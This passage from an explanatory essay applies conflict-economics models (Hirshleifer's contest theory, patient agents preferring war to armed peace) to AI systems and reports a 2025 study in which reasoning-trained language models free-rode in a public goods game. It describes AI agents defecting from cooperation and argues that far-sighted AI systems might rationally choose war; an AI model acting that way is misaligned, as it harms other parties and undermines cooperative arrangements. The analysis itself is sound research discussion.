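The effect is even larger for a small minority like the one in Christiano's argument. If one side has 198 units and the other has 2, the smaller side spends everything on fighting. The larger side's best response is to spend 18 units, which leaves 180 units of income to divide. The smaller side gets 10 per cent of that income with 1 per cent of the resources. If m is 3, it gets only about 1.4 per cent.

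Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008), in *The Paradox of Power*, likewise conclude that the richer side gains relative to the poorer only when conflict is decisive enough. More decisive fighting is therefore bad for evenly matched rivals but can protect a large majority. These figures assume that all income can be seized and that defenders have no advantage, so a majority with good locks and courts would lose much less.

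Decisive fighting may also destroy the balance. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, argues that a world without a ruler can last only if extra fighting effort brings sharply diminishing returns and everyone earns enough to survive. Otherwise it may collapse into disorder or a hierarchy. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, notes that the balance in Hirshleifer's model breaks down abruptly once decisiveness exceeds 1, but finds that it can survive higher values if each side is a group whose members are tempted to leave the fighting to others.

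Patient agents may choose war over an armed peace. Suppose each side has 100 units a year, spends 50 on weapons and lives on the other 50. A war would destroy this year's income, but the winner would have all 200 units in every later year and no need for weapons. With an even chance of winning, each side would give up 50 this year for an expected gain of 50 in each later year. An agent would therefore fight if it gave each year more than half the weight of the year before.

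Garfinkel and Skaperdas consider this a neglected explanation for war, because it doesn't depend on either side having secrets or making mistakes. The result is worrying for AI systems that value the distant future as much as the present. But it still depends on a commitment problem. If both sides could reliably promise to disarm, each would have 100 units every year, as much as they would get on average from the war, without losing the first year's income.

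### Do better reasoners cooperate more?

A public goods game tests whether agents will cooperate when each has a reason not to. Suppose four players have 10 tokens each and can put any number into a shared pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. A player gets back only half a token for each one contributed, so keeping everything leaves that player with the most tokens, whatever the others do. Yet each player ends with 20 tokens if everyone contributes everything, compared with 10 if nobody contributes. If only one player keeps everything and the rest contribute everything, that player ends with 25 tokens and the others with 15 each.

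Punishment can change this. If each of the three contributors pays 1 token to take 3 from the free-rider, the free-rider drops from 25 to 16 and would have done better by contributing. But each contributor drops from 15 to 14 and would rather leave the punishing to someone else.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested language models in a game of this kind, where players could enforce a norm of contributing. Traditional models cooperated robustly, about as much as people do. Models trained to reason at length often failed to sustain cooperation. They tended to choose strategies that made sense for each player but left the group worse off.

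This fits the theory in one respect, because reasoning helps a player see that free-riding pays but doesn't let the player bind the others. The models couldn't inspect each other's code or sign a self-enforcing contract, so the experiment doesn't test the abilities that Clifton and colleagues hope will prevent conflict. The traditional models may have cooperated because they were imitating how people usually play, in which case they might do worse in an unfamiliar game.

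*Corrupted by Reasoning* studied simulated agents in an artificial setting, and it warns against treating their behaviour as evidence of intentions or moral reasoning. It appeared in June 2025, so it covers none of the stronger models released since. Different training might also produce reasoning models that cooperate. The poor results don't show that better reasoning must undermine cooperation, because an agent that reasons well and expects to meet the same partners again can see that they may stop helping if it free-rides.
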